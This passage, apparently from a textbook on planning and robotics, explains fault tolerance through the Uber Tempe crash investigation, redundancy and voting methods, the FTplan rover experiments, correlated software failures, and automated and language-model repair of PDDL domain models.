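Blocking a command is also safe only if the machine can do without it, so engineers need to identify a safe state in which the machine can wait without causing harm. Railways have a fairly good one, since the signals can turn red and the trains can stop. A rover can usually stand still, though not for long if it needs to reach sunlight before its battery runs down. An aircraft in flight has no safe way to stop. According to Crestani and colleagues, when a robot can't recover from a fault by itself, people usually switch it off in a safe state and end the mission.

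Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, calls for high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise in the system or in its surroundings. It mentions redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. It doesn't prescribe particular run-time checks or set an acceptable number of false alarms, so these choices are left largely to designers. The article doesn't apply directly to cars, which come under separate vehicle-approval rules.

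### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator on board to supervise it. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct what the software had done.

The car was in the right-hand lane at about 44 miles an hour, and the woman was crossing from its left. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact:

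| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately staying still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
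| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The left-hand column of results contains perception errors. The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian and kept changing its classification of her. Such errors are common enough that the NTSB thought developers should expect and plan for them.

The wrong predictions also came from rules that people had written. Whenever the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, even though the car had measured her moving steadily across the road for more than four seconds. The software assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would generally follow the lane. A monitor that compared each prediction with the object's next position could have shown that the predictions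 were failing, but only if it kept the earlier positions when the classification changed.

Another rule let the software give a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road only near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. Despite this faulty rule, the software might have predicted the woman's path from her speed and direction if it had consistently recognised her as a pedestrian. A better rule about earlier positions might also have made up for the faulty perception.

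Uber knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks but had not put this knowledge into its software. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they had met such pedestrians. The operators' training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for these encounters.

1.2 seconds before the impact, the software detected an emergency, which its designers had defined as a situation that needed unusually hard or sudden braking. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During the delay, the software was meant to check the hazard again, or the operator was meant to take over. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

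When the one-second delay ended, the car was 0.2 seconds from impact. The software was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent a collision, and by then it couldn't. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

Removing the delay would not have prevented the collision. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching the limit would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the 1.2 seconds available. Braking immediately could still have reduced the impact speed, but the design ruled out hard braking for that purpose.

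The car also had automatic emergency braking, fitted by its manufacturer, Volvo, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists and could have acted as a separate safety bag. Uber's software switched this system off whenever it was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic. A test by the British organisation Thatcham Research supports them, though. The same model of car either avoided a moving dummy with a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

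The operator was the only remaining check. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It did not blame her conduct alone, because research consistently finds that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and it rarely reviewed recordings from the camera facing the operator.

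After the crash, Uber's engineers changed most of these rules. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it allowed for people crossing anywhere. It could brake hard just to soften an impact, and braking could build up four times as fast. The engineers shortened the one-second delay in stages, then removed it. They also moved their radars to another frequency and set priorities for the brakes, so that Volvo's system could stay on.

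Uber reported that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence of how often the software would brake needlessly at 45. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The new software had better perception and better rules, so the simulation doesn't show whether either improvement alone would have been enough.

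## Recovering with several different domain models and heuristics

If the rover with the folded antenna receives no confirmation of its first transmission and plans again with the same faulty domain model, it will transmit again.

Suppose the rover also carries a second domain model, written by other people, that includes the missing precondition. With this model, the planner returns a four-step plan to raise the antenna, transmit both pictures and drive home. The rover completes its mission even though nobody has found the fault in the first model. This is an example of diversification, the use of several differently built domain models or heuristics so that one can stand in for another. It works here only because the second model doesn't have the same gap as the first.

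### Taking turns or voting

Powell and colleagues trace the idea of comparing dissimilar computations to a nineteenth-century analysis of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers. Software engineers developed two main forms of it in the 1970s.

A recovery block runs its programs one at a time. An acceptance test checks the first program's result. For a program that calculates square roots, the test could square the answer and compare it with the input. If the result fails the test, the block runs a second program, and then a third if the second also fails. If they all fail, the recovery block has failed, and the system should go into a safe state.

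N-version programming runs several programs side by side and takes a vote on their results. It needs no acceptance test, so it can be used where nobody knows how to check an answer independently. In the railway interlocking at Rome's Termini station, for example, three computers run programs that different teams wrote in different languages. If one computer's result differs from the other two, a separate device cuts the power to that computer's transmitter.

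The flight controls of the Airbus A320 combine features of both. Each computer has two halves that run differently designed programs on the same inputs. Only one half moves the control surfaces, but if the two halves' results diverge, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. Two types of computer, from different manufacturers, can control the aircraft's pitch, so there are four different pitch programs.

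Writing a program several times is expensive, but it doesn't multiply the whole cost, because the teams share some of the work, including the requirements. Powell and colleagues cite a study of one working system in which fault tolerance added 42% to 71% to the cost of development, from functional specification to system test.

### Why planners can't vote

Voting works for flight controls because two correct programs should give nearly the same position for a control surface, but correct planners may give completely different plans.

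With the corrected domain model, the rover has 92 shortest plans for photographing sites A and B, transmitting both pictures and returning to base. It can visit either site first, and each order leaves 46 ways to fit in raising the antenna and making the two transmissions. If three faultless planners each chose one of these plans at random, the chance that at least two would choose the same plan would be about 3%. A vote would almost always end without a majority, so the rover would reject three good plans.

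Planners with the same search method and domain model would agree more often, but they would also make the same mistakes. Powell and colleagues therefore ruled out voting and comparison for planners and built on recovery blocks instead. They then needed another way to detect bad plans.

### The fault-tolerant planner from Toulouse

In *Fault Tolerant Planning for Critical Robots*, Lussier, Gallien and colleagues (2007) proposed diversification to guard against development faults in domain models and heuristics. In their planner, a component called FTplan coordinates two or more ordinary planners with different knowledge. FTplan has to be simple enough for engineers to show, or at least reasonably assume, that it has no faults.

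The design includes four ways to detect an error:

- A watchdog timer detects a search that is too slow or has frozen.
- A plan analyzer checks a finished plan before the robot carries it out.
- A plan failure detector reports when an action fails.
- A goal checker tests whether the robot has really achieved each goal.

In the version that runs one planner at a time, these checks fit together as follows:

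1. FTplan chooses a planner that has not yet failed from the current state. If the robot's last plan failed during execution, FTplan avoids the planner that made it, unless no other is left. It sends a request and starts the timer.
2. If the timer runs out, FTplan marks the planner as failed and tries the next one.
3. If a plan arrives in time, the analyzer checks it. If the plan fails the check, FTplan marks the planner as failed and tries the next one.
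4. If the plan passes, FTplan clears all the failure marks and the robot carries out the plan. The goal checker updates the list of goals still to achieve. If an action fails, FTplan turns to another planner, which starts from the robot's new state.
5. If every planner fails in a row from the same state, FTplan reports that the mission has failed, so that the operator knows and the system can go into a safe state.

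If FTplan has used every planner and some goals remain, it starts again with the full set, including planners whose plans have failed. A correct plan can fail because of an obstacle that no planner could have known about. A planner with a faulty domain model can also be useful when the fault has no effect. For example, the rover's faulty model is adequate for driving home.

On the rover, FTplan would start with the faulty domain model and get the seven-step plan. After the first transmission, the goal checker would find no confirmation and keep sent(A) on the list of goals. FTplan would then ask the second planner for a plan, and the rover would raise its antenna. Recovery depends on the goal checker using evidence from the orbiter. If it relied only on the faulty domain model's predictions, it would mark the picture as sent, and FTplan would never switch planners.

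Trying planners in turn can also waste time. If each planner has a limit of one minute, a search that hangs delays the second planner by a minute, and a robot usually halts its other activities while it replans. In the other version of FTplan, the planners run at the same time, so the second plan may be ready when the first planner times out. This takes more computing power, and it helps less when an action fails halfway through a plan, because a plan made for the old state may no longer fit the new one.

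### Simulated missions with injected faults

To test FTplan, the Toulouse researchers gave it two copies of IxTeT, a planner that schedules actions in time. The first copy used a domain model that had already worked on a real robot, indoors and outdoors. The second used a new model that they had deliberately made different. The old model gave the rover's position as a pair of coordinates, while the new one used named places, such as the starting point and the sites to photograph. The new model couldn't represent a rover that had stopped between named places, so it needed an extra action for driving from an arbitrary point to a named one.

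The researchers compared two simulated rovers, one with only the old domain model and one with both models and FTplan. Each rover had to photograph rocks, communicate with an orbiter during fixed periods, and return to its starting point. There were four missions and four worlds with different obstacles. In the hardest combination, the rover had to take five photographs and meet four communication periods in a square 12 metres wide with five long, thin obstacles.

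To imitate development faults, the researchers made 28 changes to the old domain model with a mutation tool, a program that introduces small errors into a file. They put each fault into the old model on both rovers but put none in the FTplan rover's second model. Small differences in timing could change the outcome of a run, so they ran each combination of mission and world three times, for a total of 48 runs per fault. At about 20 minutes per run, each fault required about 16 hours of simulation.

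When faults were injected, the rover with FTplan missed a smaller share of every kind of goal. Powell and colleagues also counted failed missions, in which the rover missed at least one goal. By this stricter measure, the second domain model reduced failures by 41% in the three easier worlds and by 29% over all four. The second figure is lower because obstacles in the fourth world often caused the planner to fail even without an injected fault. *Fault tolerant planning*, the later Toulouse article, reports no significant effect on performance.

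FTplan didn't fully compensate for faults in a domain model, since a rover with a single fault-free model still did better than the FTplan rover with a fault in one of its two models. The prototype had no plan analyzer, because designing one was a research topic in its own right, so the rover discovered most bad plans by carrying them out. By then, some goals could be out of reach. For example, a rover that spends a whole communication period transmitting through a folded antenna has missed that period, even if its next plan is better. Powell and colleagues concluded that the next improvement would have to come from checking plans on board before the rover acts on them.

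The second domain model could provide such a check. Before the rover left base, a plan validator using that model would reject the seven-step plan at its first transmission step. For the two models in the experiment, the validator would first have to translate coordinates into named places. The check would also make the rover more cautious, sometimes too cautious. If either model wrongly required daylight for transmitting, the rover could never send a picture at night, whereas FTplan without the check could still try the other model.

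The experiment is good evidence that switching works when one domain model is faulty and the other is not. It doesn't measure how often that happens in practice, because the researchers chose where to put the faults. On a real rover, nobody would know whether the second model had the same fault as the first.

### Different heuristics for one domain model

Diversification can also help when the domain model is right but the search is too slow. FF already diversifies its search to some extent, since it starts with fast hill-climbing and falls back on a complete search. In Briefcaseworld, where the versions of FF with the pruning rule solved nothing, a planner that ran the pruned search for ten seconds and then the unpruned one would have solved a typical task in about 16 seconds. It would also have kept most of the benefit of pruning on other tasks.

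Suppose two heuristics have opposite strengths. On one task, the first finds a plan in 2 seconds and the second takes 400. On another, the times are reversed. The planner has no advance information about which kind of task it has.

| Method | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| First heuristic only | 2 seconds | 400 seconds |
| Fixed order, 60 seconds for the first heuristic | 2 seconds | 62 seconds |
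| Both at once, sharing one processor | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Both at once, on two processors | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |

When both searches run at once, the planner uses the first valid answer. Running them in a fixed order takes less memory, because the planner can clear the first search before it starts the second. But engineers then have to choose the time limits, and a limit that is too short can stop a search just before it succeeds.

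In planning, a portfolio is a collection of planners or search methods. Fast Downward Stone Soup, which runs a series of searches with time limits based on earlier test results, won the satisficing track of the 2018 planning competition. Delfi, which won that year's optimal track, instead used a neural network to choose one planner for each task. Both methods depend on new tasks resembling those used for tuning. A portfolio tuned on delivery tasks may give most of its time to the wrong search when planning for a rover.

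The rover should accept the first plan that it can still finish in time, which may not be the first valid plan found. Suppose it has to be at a site in ten minutes. One search takes ten seconds and finds a drive of 9 minutes and 55 seconds, so the rover would arrive five seconds late. Another search takes four minutes but finds a drive of five minutes, so the rover would arrive with a minute to spare.

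In 1995, Ing-Ray Chen, Farokh Bastani and Ta-Wei Tsao defined the reliability of a planner in a real-time system as the probability that the system plans and carries out a response before the deadline. The system can fail to do so even when the planner's program has no bugs, because a heuristic may take too long or lead to a poor plan. A 1997 follow-up applied the analysis to planners that run in parallel.

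If each of two searches misses the deadline on 20% of tasks, and the misses are independent, both miss it on only

$$0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04,$$

or 4% of tasks. In practice, a task that is hard for one heuristic is often hard for another, so the figure will usually be higher. Sharing one processor raises it further, because each search then gets only half the time.

None of this helps with the antenna, because every search in the portfolio uses the same domain model.

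### Versions that fail together

Diversification depends on different versions failing on different occasions. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested this assumption for ordinary software. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million randomly generated tests.

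The programs were good individually. Six versions never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer on 99% of the tests. But more than one version failed on 1,255 of the tests:

| Versions that failed on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

If the versions had failed independently, at the rates Knight and Leveson measured, there would have been only about 130 such tests. The difference was far too large to be due to chance.

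Supporters of N-version programming objected that the students had not followed the full method, which has strict rules for keeping teams apart and for settling unclear points in the specification. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested only whether the versions failed independently, and had not claimed that using several versions was useless.

Their data show a large benefit from voting. On average, a single version failed on about 700 tests in a million. A majority vote of three randomly chosen versions would have been wrong on about 37 in a million, an improvement of about 19 times. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have been wrong on only about one. Powell and colleagues cite a later analysis of the same data that also found a substantial improvement over a single version. The experiment therefore supports using several versions, but not predicting their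 combined reliability by multiplying their failure rates.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why separate teams can produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a newly written version fails on input $x$. The probability that two separately written versions both fail on a random input is then

$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

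The first term on the right is what the rate of joint failure would be if failures were independent. The second measures how much difficulty varies across inputs, so any variation makes joint failures more common.

For a rover, suppose a newly written domain model fails on 10% of missions. If every mission is equally difficult, two models both fail on 1% of missions. But suppose instead that 80% of missions are easy and never cause a failure, while on the other 20% each model has an even chance of failing. Each model still fails on 10% of missions, but both now fail on

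$$0.2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.05,$$

or 5%. The teams need not copy each other or even make the same mistake. They only need to find the same missions difficult.

FTplan's second domain model reduces this risk because it uses only named places, so an error in calculating coordinates can't occur in it. But the two models can still omit the same fact. If both teams learn about the rover from the same manual, and the manual doesn't mention the antenna, neither team is likely to include the precondition.

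The same problem can affect the check between the versions. Powell and colleagues name related faults among the programs, or between a program and the acceptance test, as the main causes of failure in recovery blocks. If FTplan's plan analyzer checks plans against requirements taken from the same manual, it will pass the same bad plans.

### Several domain models from one language model

Language models have made it much cheaper to write a second domain model. An engineer can have twenty versions written for a few dollars. How much these versions diversify the domain knowledge depends on how often they share a fault.

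The tests by Oswald and colleagues give some indirect evidence. Only 34 of GPT-5 mini's 160 domain models were perfect, but every domain had at least one, so no fault that the scoring could detect appeared in all 20 models for a domain. A system that could try the models in turn and recognise success would eventually have found a good one.

It might have taken many attempts. If perfect models were spread evenly across the domains, the chance that five models in a row all had a fault would be

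$$(126/160)^5 \approx 0.30.$$

The chance is higher if some domains are harder than others, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave. A rover also can't test five domain models by carrying out their plans if the first bad plan may damage it.

Using language models from different companies should help, but probably less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of benchmark results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between larger and more accurate models, even from different companies. The study didn't test PDDL, so the 60% figure doesn't apply directly to domain models, but it does suggest that engineers should measure how often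 their versions fail together before counting on any gain.

The language models also usually receive the same English description. If it leaves out the antenna, language models that know about radios may still add the precondition, but if it leaves out a peculiarity of this one rover, every version would lack it. Giving each language model a different source, such as the radio manual, the test records or a description from the rover's drivers, might make the versions more diverse than using different language models would.

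### One plan for many possible domain models

FTplan uses one domain model at a time and switches when something goes wrong. If engineers suspect where a domain model may be wrong, a planner can instead look for one plan that works whichever of the suspected errors are real.

Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, let engineers mark preconditions and effects as possible instead of certain. Each mark has a weight, the engineer's estimate of how likely the precondition or effect is to be real. If there is no estimate, the weight is one half. A domain model with $K$ such marks stands for $2^K$ complete domain models, since each doubtful item is either real or not. The robustness of a plan is the total probability of the complete models in which it reaches the goal:

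$$R(\pi) = \sum_{i\,:\,\pi \text{ succeeds in } D_i} \Pr(D_i).$$

Suppose the rover's engineers have two doubts. They think that transmitting probably requires a raised antenna, and give this a weight of 0.9. They also think that driving may require a folded antenna, because a bump could snap a raised one off, and give this a weight of 0.2. The rover has no action for folding the antenna again. If the two doubts are independent, there are four possible domain models:

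| Transmitting needs the antenna up | Driving needs it folded | Probability | Never raise it | Raise it at B, transmit, drive home | Drive home, raise it, transmit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.18 | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Yes | No | 0.72 | Fails | Works | Works |
| No | Yes | 0.02 | Works | Fails | Works |
| No | No | 0.08 | Works | Works | Works |
| | **Robustness** | | **0.10** | **0.80** | **1.00** |

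A planner that treated both doubts as unfounded would choose the first plan because it is one step shorter. The third plan takes no longer than the second and works in all four domain models, so the rover can follow it without finding out which model is right.

The choice of weights can greatly change a plan's calculated robustness. In an abstract two-action example from Nguyen and colleagues, a plan works in six of eight possible domain models, so its robustness is 0.75 if all eight are equally likely. Raising the weight of one possible precondition from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces this to 0.55. Engineers seldom have data for setting such weights, so a small difference in robustness between two plans may mean very little.

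The number of possible domain models also grows quickly, from 1,024 with ten doubts to about 10¹⁸ with sixty. Nguyen and colleagues avoid listing them all by adding a hidden fact for each doubt that stays true or false throughout the mission. An existing kind of planner can then search for a plan that needs no observations along the way and whose chance of success reaches a given threshold. This let them use Probabilistic-FF, a planner related to FF, although they note that the translation causes problems with larger tasks.

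Their method also assumes that trying an impossible action does no harm. If an action's precondition isn't met, the action has no effect and the plan continues, so the planner can include backup actions in case an earlier one doesn't work. This assumption is reasonable for a radio transmission that nobody receives, but not for a rover that breaks its antenna by driving with it up.

Backups help only if they don't share the same flaw. Suppose a warehouse has robots of several makes, and each make has a 70% chance of a design flaw that prevents it from lifting a certain parcel. If the flaws are independent, a plan that tries $m$ makes has a robustness of

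$$1 - 0.7^m.$$

| Makes the plan tries | Robustness |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.66 |

Trying three robots of the same make leaves the robustness at 0.30, because either all of them have the flaw or none does. Repeated attempts with a single robot don't raise it either. Retrying can help when a robot drops a parcel at random, which is the main difference between ordinary bad luck and uncertainty about the domain model.

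These methods require engineers to know where their knowledge is doubtful, because they can't mark a precondition as possible if they have never thought of it. Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang (2020), in *Domain Concretization from Examples*, instead use human demonstrations to find where a model may be incomplete. In their example, a robot has to deliver objects from a 3D printer, but its domain model contains nothing about temperature. A person applies a coolant to a freshly printed object before delivering it. According to the robot's model, the coolant is unnecessary. Sharma and colleagues assume that people don't take needless steps, so they treat the demonstration as a sign that the model lacks something.

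Their program then adds unknown facts to the domain model until it finds versions that explain the demonstrations. In each version, the demonstrated plan must reach the goal, must fail if any step is left out, and must cost no more than any other plan. Several versions usually pass, and the program prefers those with the fewest additions. It then looks for a plan that works in as many of them as possible. When Sharma and colleagues tested the method on correct domain models from which they had removed facts, it raised the success rate of the plans without adding much to their cost.

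For the rover, a demonstration in which an operator raises the antenna before transmitting would reveal the omission. However, if the operator raised it just before driving home, the program might infer that driving requires a raised antenna. A plan that raises the antenna early would work under either explanation. The method also fails if people take unnecessary steps out of habit, because the program will infer false requirements to explain those steps.

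### Plans that tolerate failed actions

Other planners prepare for a limited number of failed actions. Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2004), in a paper also called *Fault Tolerant Planning*, give each action a normal effect and one or more failure effects. An $n$-fault-tolerant plan reaches the goal if no more than $n$ actions fail. They compare such a plan to a twin-engine aircraft, which can survive losing one engine but perhaps not both.

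To find such a plan, the planner adds a count of failures to each state and, like Pineda and Zilberstein's planner, assumes that no more will occur once the count reaches $n$. For $n = 1$, the result is a main plan and a recovery plan for every state that a single failure could lead to. This is less demanding than requiring a plan that succeeds after any number of failures, which often doesn't exist.

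Consider again a ten-step plan in which each step works 90% of the time. The chance that nothing fails is 35%. The chance of at most one failure is

$$0.9^{10} + 10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^9 \approx 0.74,$$

and the chance of at most two is about 93%. The real figures for a fault-tolerant plan would be somewhat lower, because recovery takes extra steps that can also fail.

*Fault-Tolerant Planning Under Uncertainty* points out that preparing for failures increases the number of states the planner has to consider. It proposes planning for a fixed number of faults and continuing to plan during the mission, which can come close to the best possible performance. *Fault Tolerant Planning* (Domshlak, 2013) shows that if each action can fail in only a few ways, a program can efficiently translate the problem into ordinary planning. An engineer could then use a fast planner such as FF.

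The "faults" in these plans are failed actions, whereas FTplan deals with faults in the domain model. A plan that tolerates failed actions still relies on the domain model to describe each action, its possible failures and how to recover from them. Suppose the rover's faulty model also includes transmission failures caused by interference. A 3-fault-tolerant plan may then allow four attempts at each transmission. That is usually enough to overcome occasional interference, but if the antenna is folded, all four attempts will fail.

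## Finding and repairing the faulty knowledge

Switching to another domain model can save a mission, but it doesn't repair the faulty one. To repair it, engineers have to work out which line of the file caused the failure and how to change it. A failed test seldom points to a single line, because a prediction usually depends on several pieces of knowledge.

### Which rule is wrong?

Suppose a rover uses three rules to predict whether its wheels will slip:

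1. Smooth ground is firm.
2. Wheels don't slip on firm ground.
3. Ground with old wheel tracks is firm.

The rover's wheels slip on a test drive over smooth ground. It had used rules 1 and 2 to predict that they wouldn't, so at least one of those rules is wrong. The wheels slip again on a drive over old tracks, where the prediction came from rules 2 and 3.

Raymond Reiter described a general method for such cases in 1987. Each failed test gives a conflict, which is a set of items that can't all be correct. The conflicts here are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. An explanation of the failures has to be a hitting set, which is a set that includes at least one item from every conflict. The smallest is {2}, but {1, 3} is a hitting set too.

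The smallest repair therefore changes rule 2. But rule 2 may be right and the other two wrong, for example if the smooth ground was loose dust and the old tracks crossed soft sand. Preferring the smallest repair makes sense when faults are rare and equally likely in every rule. If each rule has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a fault in rule 2 alone is 19 times as likely as faults in exactly rules 1 and 3. But if rule 2 has worked for years and has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, while the other two are new and have a 10% chance each, faults in exactly rules 1 and 3 are about 12 times as likely as a fault in rule 2 alone.

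Another test can give better evidence than such estimates. Engineers could press a probe into the ground to confirm that it is firm and then drive over it. If the wheels slip, rule 2 is wrong.

### The domain repair problem

In 2023, Lin, Grastien and Bercher, in *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, applied this method to planning. An engineer supplies a plan that should work but that the domain model rejects, much as a programmer writes a test case. A program then looks for the fewest changes that make the model accept the plan. Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025), in *Told You That Will Not Work*, added plans that should fail. The program now receives:

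- a domain model;
- good plans, which must work, each with its starting state and goal;
- bad plans, which must fail, each with the number of the step that should fail first.

An edit adds or removes one precondition or one effect of an action. The program can't invent facts or actions. A solution is a smallest set of edits that makes every good plan work and every bad plan fail at the stated step. Without the size requirement, the program could make any good plan work by deleting all the preconditions and letting the last action achieve every goal.

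Robots can often identify the failing step because the control software or a simulator records which action went wrong. But on the rover with the folded antenna, every action appears to succeed, so someone has to trace the missing picture back to the transmission.

### Adding the antenna precondition

The program works in a loop. Here, a conflict is a set of edits, at least one of which is needed to fix a particular test.

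1. Find a smallest set of edits that includes at least one from every conflict found so far. At the start there are no conflicts, so the set is empty.
2. Apply these edits to a copy of the domain model and run every test plan.
3. If every test comes out right, return the edits and stop.
4. Otherwise, compute a new conflict from each test that came out wrong and go back to step 1.

Suppose the engineers supply two plans for photographing site A. In the bad plan, the rover drives to A, photographs it, transmits the picture and drives home. This plan must fail at step 3. The good plan is the same except that the rover raises its antenna before transmitting. The faulty domain model accepts both plans, so the program lists the edits that could help to stop the bad plan at step 3:

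| Edit | Does the bad plan fail at step 3? | Does the good plan work? |
|---|---|---|
| Photographing no longer produces a picture | Yes | No |
| Transmitting requires the rover to be at the site | No | Yes |
| Transmitting requires the rover to be away from the site | Yes | No |
| Transmitting requires that the picture has already gone out | Yes | No |
| Transmitting requires that the picture has not yet gone out | No | Yes |
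| Transmitting requires that there is no picture | Yes | No |
| Transmitting requires a folded antenna | No | No |
| Transmitting requires a raised antenna | Yes | Yes |

The program doesn't have this table in advance. Suppose it tries the edit in the top row. The bad plan now fails where it should, but the good plan also fails because there is no picture to transmit. This is a conditional conflict, because if photographing produces no picture, the repair needs another edit, such as removing the picture precondition from transmit. That would make two edits, so the program tries the other single edits before any pairs. After at most eight attempts, it reaches the raised-antenna precondition, the only single edit that gives the correct result on both tests.

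The program would have found nothing to repair without the bad plan, because the faulty model accepts every good plan. Lin and colleagues showed this in a block-stacking domain from which they had removed the precondition that a block must be clear. Their 2023 program, which uses only good plans, restored none of the missing preconditions, while the 2025 program restored all of them in each of five runs.

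The good plan also has to be informative. Suppose that in this plan the rover photographs A, drives home, raises its antenna and transmits from base. Then requiring the rover to be away from the site corrects both tests with one edit, as does requiring a raised antenna, and the program picks between them arbitrarily. If it picks the wrong one, the rover in the repaired model can't transmit a picture from the site it shows, but can still transmit from base with its antenna folded.

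### How hard the search is

Finding a repair is computationally hard. A domain model with 100 possible edits has 161,700 sets of three edits and about 75 million sets of five. Lin and colleagues proved that deciding whether a repair of a given size exists is NP-complete, even if the engineers supply only bad plans. They did this by turning any hitting-set problem into a repair problem with a one-step bad plan for each set. The result applies to models whose actions have no variables. For actions with variables, such as drive(x, y), the problem is NP-hard and may be harder than NP-complete.

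Engineers might prefer to state a rule instead of listing plans, for example that the rover must raise its antenna before it first transmits. One such rule covers infinitely many plans. *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL to Express Which Solutions* (Sheng and Bercher, 2026) shows that repairing a model to satisfy such rules is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself. Testing even one candidate repair requires solving a planning problem, because the program must search the repaired model for a plan that breaks the rule.

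Repair, like planning, can be easier in ordinary cases than in the worst case. *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans* (Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot, 2026) describes a repair program from LAAS-CNRS that first checks whether the plan works with no edits, then looks for a repair with one edit, then two, and so on. It found a smallest repair within a minute in all but seven of 4,655 test cases, each with one good plan. About 96% of the cases needed three edits or fewer, which helps to explain the speed. The program doesn't yet accept bad plans, so it couldn't find the antenna fault. Lin and colleagues' 2025 program does, and it repaired almost all of its test domains within 100 seconds.

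### Passing the tests without finding the fault

A repair can make every test pass without correcting the actual error. In the 2023 experiments by Lin and colleagues, about three-quarters of the program's edits undid a real error. The researchers could measure this only because they had introduced the errors themselves. Engineers working with a real domain model don't know what its errors are, so the researchers expected them to review each suggestion and reject the implausible ones.

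Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher tested whether language models could do better. In August 2026 they reported results for 12 planning domains with randomly injected errors. For each repair they calculated two figures. The test pass rate is the share of test plans that come out right. The F1 score measures how closely the repair matches the true one, which undoes exactly the injected errors. It combines precision, the share of the proposed edits that are correct, with recall, the share of the true edits that the repair includes:

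$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose a domain model has three errors and a repair makes two edits, one of which is correct. The repair has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.4, but it might still pass every test.

| Method | Information given | F1 | Test pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues' 2025 program | Domain model and test plans | 0.49 | 1.00 |
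| GLM 5.2 | Domain model only | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Domain model and test plans | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The program runs until it passes every test, but its recall was only 0.41, so it left more than half of the injected errors in place. Nothing prompts the program to correct an error that no test plan exposes. It also ignores names, so it would treat "antenna-raised" like a random string.

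A language model can use the names. Without seeing the test plans, GLM 5.2 found 83% of the true edits on average, but its pass rate fell to 0.06 in a domain based on a solitaire card game. One missing or mistaken edit can cause this if nearly every test plan uses the same action. A repair with an excellent F1 score isn't good enough for an engineer if the good plans no longer work.

Supplying the test plans raised the best pass rate to 0.92 but didn't improve the best F1 score, and the solitaire domain stayed at 0.06. Long test plans may be part of the reason, since some prompts exceeded the models' length limits.

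Language models are improving quickly at this task. With only the domain model and default settings, the best model released in 2025 scored an F1 of 0.53, and the best from 2026 scored 0.85. Nearly all the models tested were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and the leading closed models would probably do better. However, the 12 domains are public, so the models may have memorized the correct files. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher also left out a domain whose names are deliberately misleading.

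They propose combining the two methods but haven't yet done so. A language model would rank the possible edits by plausibility, and a program would search for the most plausible repair that passes every test. Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot note that their program could account for such preferences by weighting each edit. In the example where the rover transmits from base, both single edits pass the tests, but the antenna edit would be more plausible based on the names. A poor ranking could still lead to the wrong repair, but that repair would pass every test.

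Human review would still be necessary. Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati point out in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* that many different repaired models usually satisfy the same requirements, and that researchers have done little work on how to choose among them.

### A robot that corrects its own limits

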